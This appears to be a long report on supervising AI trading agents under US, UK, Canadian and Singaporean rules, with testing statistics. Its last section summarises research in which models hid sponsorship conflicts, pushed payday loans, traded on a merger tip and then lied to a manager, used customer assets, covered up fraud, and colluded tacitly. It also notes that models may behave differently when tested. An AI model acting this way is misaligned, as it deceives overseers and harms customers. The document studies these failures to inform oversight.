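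Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The most experienced classified 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

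When an agent rarely makes mistakes, its reviewer may be more likely to miss them, because people overlook a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Similarly, a customer who has approved 99 sensible trades may well approve the next without reading it.

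These experiments did not involve customers approving trades, and people may pay more attention when their own money is at stake. Approval would probably still stop an obvious surprise, such as an options trade for a customer who expected only index funds. It is much less likely to stop twenty purchases of $350 each, because each one looks harmless on its own. The approval screen would help more if it showed that the next purchase would raise chip makers from 17.5 to 21 per cent of the account.

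### Are sampling and alerts enough?

Brokers can reasonably object to demands that they approve every trade an AI agent makes, because they do not review every human trade in detail either. FINRA's guidance on Rule 3110 lets them use a risk-based system in which software screens all transactions and principals examine the most important ones.

Suppose one in a thousand of the 95,000 daily trades, or 95 a day, is seriously unsuitable. A random daily sample of 500 trades has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of them, rising to about 92 per cent over five days. Sampling would therefore probably reveal within a week that the agent has a problem, but it would miss more than 99 per cent of the unsuitable trades.

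Alerts work better when the firm knows what to look for. If software flags the riskiest 1 per cent of trades, staff have about 950 to review each day. Spending five minutes on each takes 13 reviewers instead of 530. If the flagged trades include 90 per cent of the bad ones, about one flagged trade in eleven is bad, which is enough to keep reviewers attentive. The broker would still have to hold flagged orders until someone reviewed them, or it would learn of most losses too late to prevent them.

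Sampling and alerts therefore seem a better use of staff time than approving every trade, as long as automatic limits stop the worst orders first. The broker can reserve human approval for unusual decisions, such as an agent's first options trade or a purchase that would exceed the customer's limit on holdings in one industry. But none of these methods is likely to catch an agent that regularly picks slightly worse funds, because no single trade looks wrong. To catch it, the broker has to compare the agent's choices across many accounts or test the agent before customers use it.

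## Testing and controlling the agent as a model

Banks have the most detailed routine in finance for testing software before it can cause losses. From 2011 to April 2026, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC on managing model risk, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. It did not apply to independent brokers such as Robinhood or to advisers such as AXA Rosenberg. A similar check might well have caught AXA Rosenberg's unit error. Regulators left AI agents out of SR 11-7's replacement, so the 2011 text is still the most complete guide to testing an agent as a model.

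### SR 11-7 from 2011 to 2026

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A typical model takes a loan applicant's income and debts and estimates the chance of default at, say, 4 per cent. A bank would misuse a model if, for instance, it applied one built on mortgage data to credit cards.

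Regulators expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models, listing each model's purpose, who was responsible for it and when it was last validated. Developers had to explain the theory and data behind a model and test it across a wide range of inputs. People with no stake in the model then validated it, usually before launch, and the bank reviewed it at least once a year.

Validation had three parts. Validators examined a model's conceptual soundness, that is, whether its design made sense, for example whether higher debts raised the estimated chance of default. Ongoing monitoring checked that the bank was running the model correctly and that the model still worked as customers and markets changed. Outcomes analysis compared the estimates with what happened. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 4 per cent chance of default, about 400 should default. If 600 do, either the model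 was wrong or conditions have changed.

The underlying principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people who could get a model changed. Whether a challenge was effective depended on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. The Aegon employee who objected to launching a fund with an unchecked model was competent enough to see the problem but lacked the influence to stop the launch.

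### Applying each step to an agent

An agent doesn't fit the definition of a model well, because its output is an order or a sentence. "Buy $2,000 of chip makers' shares" contains a number but doesn't estimate anything. The underlying language model does estimate the probability of each next word, but that doesn't help much to fit the agent to the definition, because nobody at the bank bases a decision on those probabilities.

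The firm has to decide what to list in the inventory. An agent consists of a language model, the firm's standing instructions, tools such as a data feed, and trading limits. Changing any of these can change the trades. The customer's instruction is probably best treated as an input, since a bank with 200,000 customers would otherwise have 200,000 models to validate. But if customers can choose from three language models, as in Robinhood's app, the bank has at least three agents to test.

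Conceptual soundness is harder to establish. The bank's staff can explain the instructions and limits they wrote, but they did not choose the language model's training data and cannot trace a trade back to a financial theory. They can still test how the agent responds to different customers. Suppose they invent 200 customers aged 30, then change only the age to 70. If the agent puts 62 per cent of the younger customers' money in shares and 61 per cent of the older customers', it is largely ignoring age. Staff can swap customers' names in the same way to look for bias. These tests cover only the details that staff think to change.

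A validator who enters the same data into a credit model twice expects the same answer. An agent given the same data may buy an index fund on one run and shares in a chip maker on the next, so the validator has no fixed output to check. Instead, the validator has to define a bad trade in advance, decide how often the bank will tolerate one, and run the agent many times to see whether it stays within that limit. Some managers may be reluctant to write the limit down because a customer's lawyer could later read it.

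SR 11-7 also covered models that a bank bought from a vendor. The bank was supposed to obtain the vendor's test results, run its own checks and plan for the model becoming unavailable. This worked tolerably for a credit score that the vendor revised every few years, but the developer of a language model may replace it within months and eventually withdraw the old version. If validation takes three months, the result may be out of date soon after the bank gets it.

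Outcomes analysis is difficult because an agent seldom makes a forecast that anyone can check. The obvious measure is the customer's return, but over short periods that is mostly luck. Suppose an agent's choices cost customers 1 percentage point a year compared with an index fund, and its return in any one year is typically about 10 points above or below the fund's. The uncertainty in the average gap shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so it would take about 400 years of results to show the shortfall with ordinary statistical confidence. Pooling accounts adds little if they all hold the same shares. Testing the agent on past markets is quicker, but the language model's training data probably covers those years, so its choices may benefit from hindsight, such as the fact that chip makers did well.

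An agent's actions can also alter what the bank measures. Banks already face a mild form of this problem with credit models, because they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An agent that buys a thinly traded share on the last day of the month may push up the share's price, which raises the account balance by which the bank judges the agent. An agent that talks to customers can also affect complaints and approval rates. If customers used to approve 80 per cent of its proposed trades and now approve 95 per cent, the proposals may have improved, or the agent may have become more persuasive. The bank needs some measures that the agent cannot influence, such as an independent reviewer's opinion of a sample of trades.

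Effective challenge works better for AI agents than the other steps do. Validators at a bank have considerable power if managers let them use it. They can refuse to approve a launch, narrow the list of investments the agent may buy, or require ordinary software that limits what the agent can do. However, many of them know more about credit statistics than about language models, and they cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic retrain a model.

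### How much testing is enough?

A step in an agent's work might be looking up a price, reading a company report or checking a limit. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and that errors at different steps are independent. Its chance of completing a 50-step task without an error is then about 60 per cent (0.99^50). To complete 99 per cent of such tasks without an error, it would have to get about 99.98 per cent of steps right, or make about one error in 5,000 steps.

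The 60 per cent figure depends on errors being independent. The agent would complete 99 per cent of tasks cleanly if every error fell in the 1 per cent that it had completely misunderstood, but only half if no task contained more than one error. An agent may also notice and correct its own mistakes, and some mistakes do no harm. A bank therefore learns fairly little from a developer's figure for accuracy per step, and should test whole tasks.

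The other calculation gives the number of trials a bank needs to show that failures are rare. If an agent fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is 0.999 to the power of *n*. That chance falls below 5 per cent at 2,995 trials. A bank that runs about 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the bank needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

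A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, since it would mean 95 seriously unsuitable trades a day in the earlier example of Robinhood's agent accounts. Showing that the rate was below one such trade a day would take about 285,000 trials without a failure.

This calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the tests resemble real use. A bank might reach 3,000 trials by writing 100 situations and rewording each one 30 times. If the agent tends to pass or fail all the versions of a situation together, the bank has closer to 100 independent trials, and can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. The result is an even less reliable guide to real use if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

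Judging the results of 3,000 trials may take much more work than running them. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need 250 hours, or about six working weeks, and the bank would have to repeat the work after every change of model. Software can detect clear failures, such as a breached limit, so that people need to judge only the harder cases. A limit written into ordinary software needs far less testing, because the same order always produces the same result. The bank can therefore reserve statistical tests for faults that no simple limit would catch.

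### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as most spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI.

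These exclusions divide an investment service oddly. A bank's robo-adviser that uses financial theory to choose a portfolio is probably using a model. The rule that later moves $360 from shares to bonds may be too simple to count as one, and an agent that does both jobs is outside the guidance. If the agent runs the robo-adviser's portfolio model and ignores the result, the guidance covers the model but not the agent's decision to ignore it.

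The new guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which number fewer than 100 of the country's roughly 4,000 banks. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models.

The new guidance still covers conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but in much less detail than SR 11-7. Orrick also points out that the regulators now care more about how rigorous a validation is than about the validators' place in the organisation, whereas SR 11-7 dealt at length with their reporting lines and pay. A bank can apply lighter checks to a model with low inherent risk and little effect on its business. If a vendor will not provide enough information for a full validation, the same principles apply,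 but the regulators leave the bank to work out how.

The guidance is not binding, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. Industry complaints help explain the lighter approach. Orrick reports that examiners had applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year. The change was also part of a wider loosening of supervision. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* lists it alongside the OCC's decision to stop examining banks for reputation risk.

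The regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking banks and others how to manage the risks of generative and agentic AI. Nearly three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. In mid-September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described a federal gap, so the request had probably not appeared by then, or at least had not led to anything.

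### The OCC's Super Intelligence framework

In *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), lawyers at Goodwin took the OCC's May report on risks to banks as a sign that guidance was coming. On 4 November the OCC published a framework, Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), but wrote it for its own examiners. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will presumably still read it closely, since it lists what an examiner may look at.

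The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance excluded. It has sixteen components grouped into six "pillars", and human review and cybersecurity each appear in two pillars. The right-hand column below gives examples for a bank whose agent manages the customer's $10,000. These examples are not the OCC's.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might check |
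|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Whether the agent may trade options or pay money out |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much customers could lose before anyone stepped in |
| Control | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Whether ordinary software enforces the 20 per cent industry limit |
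| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human review, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency | Which executive is responsible and what alerts that person receives |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | How fast the bank can stop every agent |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | Whether staff repeated the tests after the last change of model |

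Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains how several of these components address the problems that SR 11-7 left unsolved. Banks may adapt the frequency and independence of their checks to a system that changes often, gives varying answers or depends on a vendor's updates. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that cause serious harm. This would help banks detect cases like the 500 customers who lose 25 per cent while the average customer gains.

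The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who watches and can intervene. These roles roughly match Mills's approver and observer. The OCC adds that a person on the loop needs the practical ability to intervene, which a manager who learns about Monday's trades on Friday does not have.

The framework also covers outside agents to a limited extent. A bank's plans for detecting and containing failures may include other companies' agents that use its app or other channels. The bank cannot validate a customer's own chatbot, but it can prepare to recognise when one starts moving savings erratically and to suspend its access.

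### Which tier would the $10,000 agent be in?

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying them by their possible consequences, how much power to act the bank has transferred to the system ("transfer of agency"), and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

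On these criteria, the $10,000 agent belongs in a high tier. It chooses investments and places orders, and if the customer has turned approvals off, nobody checks a trade beforehand. A mistaken purchase is only partly reversible because the agent has to sell at the new price. Morrison Foerster lists other factors that support a high tier, including sensitive data, decisions that are hard to explain and a model that another company controls.

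The separate account limits each customer's loss to $10,000, provided the agent cannot borrow or sell options. But a bank assigns a risk tier to the use as a whole rather than to each customer's account. If a new model caused 20,000 accounts to lose $1,800 each before the bank had finished its weekly review, customers would lose $36 million in total. An agent that could also send money to strangers would belong in the highest tier, because the bank might never recover a payment.

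An agent that only proposes trades and waits for approval would nominally be one tier lower, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that a bank should not lower the tier much if most customers approve everything. Restricting the agent to a few index funds would do more to justify a lower tier, because it reduces the possible loss even if nobody checks the trades.

### What an examiner can do about a badly tested agent

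An examiner who found that a bank had never tested its agent would traditionally have issued a matter requiring attention, which is a formal instruction to fix a problem. This is now harder because the OCC and FDIC adopted standards in August 2026 that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Sanneh (2026) wrote in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the change leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk.

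Missing tests look like a process and documentation problem until somebody loses money. Even then, a loss of $36 million is only 0.12 per cent of a $30 billion bank's assets. An agent could therefore seriously harm thousands of customers without threatening the bank, and the examiner might have to find a breach of law to justify formal criticism. The examiner could still give informal advice, but a bank under pressure to launch could disregard it.

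In October, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap these limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Supporters of the limits argue that examiners used to spend too much time on paperwork that had little to do with whether a bank was safe. That complaint is fair when the problem is a missing signature in a spreadsheet's validation file, but it is less persuasive for an agent, because evidence from before launch may be the only warning an examiner gets.

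### The state examiners' guide

The OCC's framework covers only the banks it supervises. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, most of them small, alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own guide to inspecting AI in September 2026, which includes risk tiers, questions for examiners to ask and documents for them to request, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

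This guide may matter more than the April guidance for a bank with, say, $2 billion in assets. Such a bank is unlikely to build an agent, but it could easily buy one from the company that supplies the rest of its software. With a list of documents to request, its managers know what to demand from the vendor before they sign. If dozens of small banks buy the same agent, several examiners may also ask one vendor for the same evidence.

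The state guide also applies to financial technology companies as well as banks, according to PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026). States license many payment companies and non-bank lenders that no federal bank regulator examines, so an agent that pays a customer's bills might come under the guide even if the company offering it is not a bank. A chatbot developer without a financial licence would still have no examiner.

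### Rules in the UK, Canada and Singapore

CRA notes that countries are diverging in how they govern models and AI. The closest UK equivalent to SR 26-2 is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025.

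| Rules | Main firms covered | Do they cover an agent? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | April 2026 |
| UK, SS1/23 | Banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital | Probably | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | Federally regulated banks, insurers and other institutions | Very likely | Takes effect in May 2027 |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | Yes | Proposed in November 2025 |

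The PRA's SS1/23 defines a model much as SR 11-7 does, but the output can be qualitative as well as quantitative. This matters for an agent because "buy an index fund" is a qualitative output. The PRA also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the bank's management of model risk, and would contact that person if a UK bank launched an untested agent. But SS1/23 does not apply in full to smaller banks, or at all to ordinary investment platforms.

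Canada includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and expects institutions to match their controls to each model's risk. Singapore's proposal has the broadest scope, explicitly covering AI agents and applying to brokers and fund managers as well as banks. Under the proposal, a firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it.

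A wider definition of "model" makes a bank responsible for testing its agent but does not specify how. A validator in London or Toronto still has no fixed output to check and depends on a developer in California for information about the model. The wider definition helps in practice because the validator has to write down what remains unknown, and a manager has to accept or refuse the risk.

### Duties that still bind a US bank

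AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, as Morrison Foerster notes in its account of the OCC framework. The broadest is to operate safely and soundly. Federal law lets regulators order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice and fine it for continuing. The regulators' safety standards also call for internal controls that suit the bank's size and activities. A bank that gave an untested agent control of customers' accounts could breach those standards, even though no guidance mentions agents.

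If a national bank has discretion over a customer's investments or charges a fee for investment advice, OCC regulations treat it as a fiduciary. The bank must review each discretionary account's assets at least once a year to decide whether they are appropriate, individually and together. It would probably notice an account with 70 per cent in chip makers at that review, but the review might come eleven months after the problem arose. The regulations also restrict dealings in which the bank has a conflict of interest. Many banking groups offer share trading through an affiliated broker, to which Regulation Best Interest and FINRA's supervision rule apply instead.

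Other duties depend on what the agent does. If it turns down loan applications, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires that the bank be able to give each applicant specific reasons. If it makes payments, Regulation E and the laws against money laundering apply. Federal law also bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which would include advertising an agent as carefully tested when it was not.

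Regulators may also be able to examine the vendor. The Bank Service Company Act lets them inspect companies that perform certain services for banks, much as if the bank had done the work itself. It is unsettled whether supplying a general-purpose language model counts as such a service. If it does, federal examiners could ask the developer directly for evidence that the bank's validators cannot get.

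### Should the guidance have left agents out?

The regulators say they excluded agents because the technology is changing too quickly. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) acknowledges that definitive guidance may well be impractical at this speed but insists that banks still have to deal with the risks. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, and similar guidance for agents might need rewriting within a year. Examiners also have a record of turning flexible guidance into a checklist. Under a checklist written for credit models, banks might produce long annual reports on language models they had already replaced.

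Excluding agents also avoids false reassurance. A bank could complete and document every step of SR 11-7 for an agent and still know little about how it would behave in a crash. With no approved procedure to follow, the bank has to think about what could go wrong. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools even without new rules.

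However, the exclusion leaves a bank with more guidance for a routine credit model than for software that can spend customers' money. Some managers may conclude from this that agents need less checking. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to that of the federal agencies.

The argument about burden is also weaker than it looks. SR 26-2 is not binding, so including agents would have added little work for banks. The regulators could have stated a few principles, acknowledged that the methods were unsettled and revised the text later. The OCC took a similar approach in November, when it said that it expects to update its framework regularly.

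The gap affects accountability most. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* proposes testing whether a bank's managers could name the person accountable for every agent in a critical process without making a phone call first. Naming that person gets harder when agents work together. For example, one agent might summarise the news, another pick shares and a third place orders. Each could pass its own tests and a misleading summary could still lead to a bad trade, so somebody has to be responsible for the whole chain.

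The regulators had good reason not to apply SR 11-7's validation methods to agents, since several of those methods do not work on agents. But a bank can still list its agents, put a named person in charge of each, have independent staff challenge the launch, and repeat the tests after a change of model. These four practices do not require a fixed output or a settled technology, and they would have been worth keeping for agents in April. The OCC's framework now includes versions of all four, but only as points an examiner may consider, and only at the banks the OCC supervises.

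## What tests of AI agents in financial roles have found

Researchers have tested language models as advisers, shoppers and traders, mostly in simulations. Some models lack the competence for the job. Others favour the firm or a sponsor over the customer, and a few pursue an ordinary goal, such as profit, by illegal means. These failures breach different duties and leave different evidence.

### Competence: advice that depends on one answer

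Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients whose ages, incomes and savings varied almost independently. They asked four OpenAI models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products, then fitted simple statistical models to find which details influenced the portfolios. For most of the OpenAI models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight. Age and time horizon carried much less, and income very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the details more evenly.

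Ross and Lo measured how heavily the models relied on a few client details with a concentration score, which adds up the squares of each detail's share of the weight. The score would be 0.1 if ten details mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its allocation to shares. When required to search the web first, all four models diversified better, but three gave different clients more similar portfolios.

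A broker whose agent effectively used only one part of the customer's investment profile would probably fail FINRA's customer-specific test. An examiner who read a few recommendations might not notice, because the agent's explanation can mention a customer's age even if age didn't affect the recommendation. Varying one customer detail at a time would expose the problem, but no US rule specifically requires a broker to do that.

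Stated risk tolerance is also risky to rely on because people's answers change. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used a US survey in which the same people answered the same question, with four possible levels of risk tolerance, in 2007 and 2009. About 41 per cent gave a different answer in 2009. The researchers then described 800 of these households to seven recent models, once with each answer, and asked how much each household should hold in shares.

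Where the answer had changed, the recommendation moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, or $2,400 to $3,500 on a $10,000 account. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people had good reason to feel differently after the 2008 crash, but the advice moved about as much overall for another group that answered six months apart with no crisis in between.

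Bakshi and colleagues also estimated how much weight an adviser should give one answer. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and income explained 0.21 of the variation in them. The weight for the answer is therefore (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If the facts suggest a 2 on the four-point scale and the customer answers 3, the best estimate is about 2.33. This weighting would make the swings 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller, but it treats any real change of mind as noise.

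Warning the models that a customer's answer was unreliable created a new problem, because they then advised customers who wanted no risk at all to hold 22 per cent in shares instead of 4 per cent. Asking the customer one clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, it cut the average swing in the advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the customer corrected the answer, and the advice still changed when the customer confirmed a change.

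A regulator would struggle to call these swings in recommendations a breach, because each recommendation fits the answer on file, which a broker may normally rely on. The firm would find the problem only by testing the same customer twice.

The choice of model can also affect the advice. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT was moderately aggressive by default and varied the most, Llama was more cautious, and Gemini took moderate risks very consistently. Robinhood's customers, who pick a model for their agent, may be picking a level of risk without knowing it. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that seven models favoured particular shares, such as Apple and Microsoft, even after attempts to remove the bias. An adviser that ignored such a bias could breach its duty of care, but the adviser would have to compare many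 accounts to detect it.

Models also differ in how well they bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate purchases for both buyers and sellers, and found that some got their users much better deals than others. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) notes that such negotiations can also end in overspending. A firm that supplied the agents could detect these problems under the UK's Consumer Duty, which would require it to look for groups of customers who did worse, including those who had picked the weaker model.

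### Loyalty: sponsors and steering

The clearest evidence on loyalty comes from a test of flight recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that they worked for a booking company and suggested, but did not insist, that the models favour sponsoring airlines. A customer then asked for a recommendation, and the options were a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

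Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 per cent of customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a compliance check that looked only for factual errors would have passed all of these conversations.

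If an investment adviser's agent behaved this way with funds, the adviser would breach its duty of loyalty by hiding a conflict of interest. A broker would breach the disclosure obligation in Regulation Best Interest, and probably the ban on putting its own interests first. An examiner could detect this fairly easily by asking for the agent's standing instructions, where the firm has written down the conflict.

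Telling an agent to put the customer first may not make it do so, so the instruction alone does not show an examiner that a firm's agent complies. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to serve only the customer, both recommended the sponsored flight more often than before in almost every condition, and often more than 90 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended reasoning turned off, became much less likely to recommend the sponsored flight whichever side the researchers told it to favour.

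Customers can reduce the influence of sponsorship by asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on twelve models. When the customer asked for the table first, the sponsored flight's share fell from 46.9 to 1 per cent across ten open-weight models, and from 53 per cent to zero across two OpenAI models.

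Maier and colleagues also tested assistants whose operator had told them to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans. When a customer in financial distress asked for help, two older OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Regulation Best Interest would not apply because a loan is not a security, so a US regulator would have to rely on the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In the UK, the Consumer Duty's rule against causing foreseeable harm fits the case well if the firm is authorised.

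An agent can serve a seller's interests even when it has no instruction to favour anybody. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces and gave agents 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best product. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time in a neutral marketplace, but 17.3 per cent of the time when the marketplace used ordinary sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and fees that appear late. The products and prices were the same in both versions.

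These agents made mistakes rather than acting disloyally. They mostly stopped looking too early, ranked the user's preferences in an order the user had never given, or bought before checking the full price. With 2,112 products to choose from, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best one in 90 per cent of neutral trials but in none of the 50 steered trials, where it always bought something from the first of 88 pages. Requiring the agent to write down the user's goal first and verify its choice before paying raised its success rate in steered trials from zero to 80 per cent. More reasoning also helped on the smaller tasks.

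A broker could exploit the same weakness by listing its own funds first in the data that outside agents read. It would probably say that it had made no recommendation, so the US best-interest rules might not apply. A UK platform would have to act in good faith toward its customers under the Consumer Duty even if it had made no recommendation. The evidence would be what agents bought before and after the platform changed its rankings.

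### Forbidden means: inside information, customers' money and collusion

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, made GPT-4 the trader in a simulated firm. Its manager wanted better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often bought the shares and then gave the manager a false reason for the trade. Researchers still use close copies of this scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026), for example, counts how often agents buy shares in an invented company after a similar tip.

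Such a trade would break insider dealing law, and US brokers and advisers must have policies to prevent it. The order would pass the Market Access Rule's checks because its price and size are normal. Surveillance staff might still find it, since they look for purchases shortly before a merger. To show that the agent's explanation was false, they would need a record of the tip it had read.

In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), named after the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Bank of Italy researchers had nine models play the chief executive of a financial firm that could use customers' assets to pay its own debts. Some models were much more willing to do this than others. They were more willing when expected profits were higher and less willing when regulation was stronger, as economists would predict.

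More recent models can still put a company's interests above the law. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents in situations where serving the company conflicted with the law. Most of the models explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime, but some resisted.

Taking customers' assets would breach the rules that require brokers to keep those assets separate from their own. Brokers regularly calculate whether they hold enough, so a large shortfall should come to light even if the agent didn't report it. Deleted evidence is a harder problem, though SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to store electronic records so that they can't be erased or so that every change leaves a trace. The rule protects only the records it covers, so a broker would be wise to store the agent's own logs the same way.

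Tests of ordinary trading have produced less dramatic results. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with two Claude models. Every conduct alert came from a self-match, where an agent's buy order is matched with its own sell order. Repeated self-matches can make a share look more actively traded than it is, and FINRA expects brokers to have procedures against them. The self-matches in these sessions could easily have resulted from clumsiness, so they may belong with the failures of competence.

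Software that rejected such orders eliminated the alerts, but in one setting Sonnet 5.5 completed about 15 per cent fewer trades on both sides of the market. A written reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's alerts. With Haiku 5.5, the reminder reduced trading but had no detectable effect on alerts.

Nandi and colleagues caution that an agent that triggers no alerts has not necessarily complied with the law. It may have broken a rule that the software does not check, or it may have hardly traded. *ReguSim* (2026), another simulation, also found that traders with few rejected orders were sometimes less active. In the same study, language models were worse at detecting market abuse than a conventional detector trained on labelled examples. This is a reason for brokers to keep their existing surveillance software when they add an AI monitor.

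Trading algorithms can also learn to compete less without any agreement. Suppose a share trades at $10, two algorithms have information that it is worth $11, and every 100 shares either one buys raise the price for both by one cent. If they compete, each buys about 3,333 shares and earns about $1,111. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises less and each earns $1,250. But either could earn about $1,406 by buying 3,750 while the other bought 2,500, so they will both keep to 2,500 only if something deters them from buying more.

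Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied collusion using simulated traders that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two ways these traders came to collude. In some markets, each trader learned that the other would punish aggressive trading. In others, the traders shared a learning bias that made them trade too cautiously, which the researchers called "artificial stupidity". Neither kind of collusion required communication or intent, and the second occurred even in efficient markets.

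This behaviour may not breach any duty to the customer, whose algorithm earns more because of it. Other investors lose, because prices reflect less information and trading becomes harder. US cartel law requires an agreement and manipulation cases generally require intent, so regulators might have no violation to charge. They would also have trouble detecting the behaviour, since every order looks normal and there are no messages to find.

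The finding applies mainly to large traders. A retail agent with $10,000 cannot move the price of most shares, although thousands of agents using the same model might make the same mistakes at the same time. Research on collusion has continued with more complex algorithms. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), for example, studies algorithms that carry out large orders.

### Are agents better than human advisers?

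Agents seem to be more consistent than people in some respects. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) describes research by Fedyk and colleagues which found that language models show circular preferences less often than people do. An example is preferring shares to bonds, bonds to cash and cash to shares, which no sensible plan could involve.

Models also follow what customers say more closely than human advisers do. In a study by Rumpf and colleagues, cited by Bakshi and colleagues, one model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice. Older research found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. A model may therefore suit customers with firm views better, but those who answer carelessly may do better with a human adviser who gives their answers less weight.

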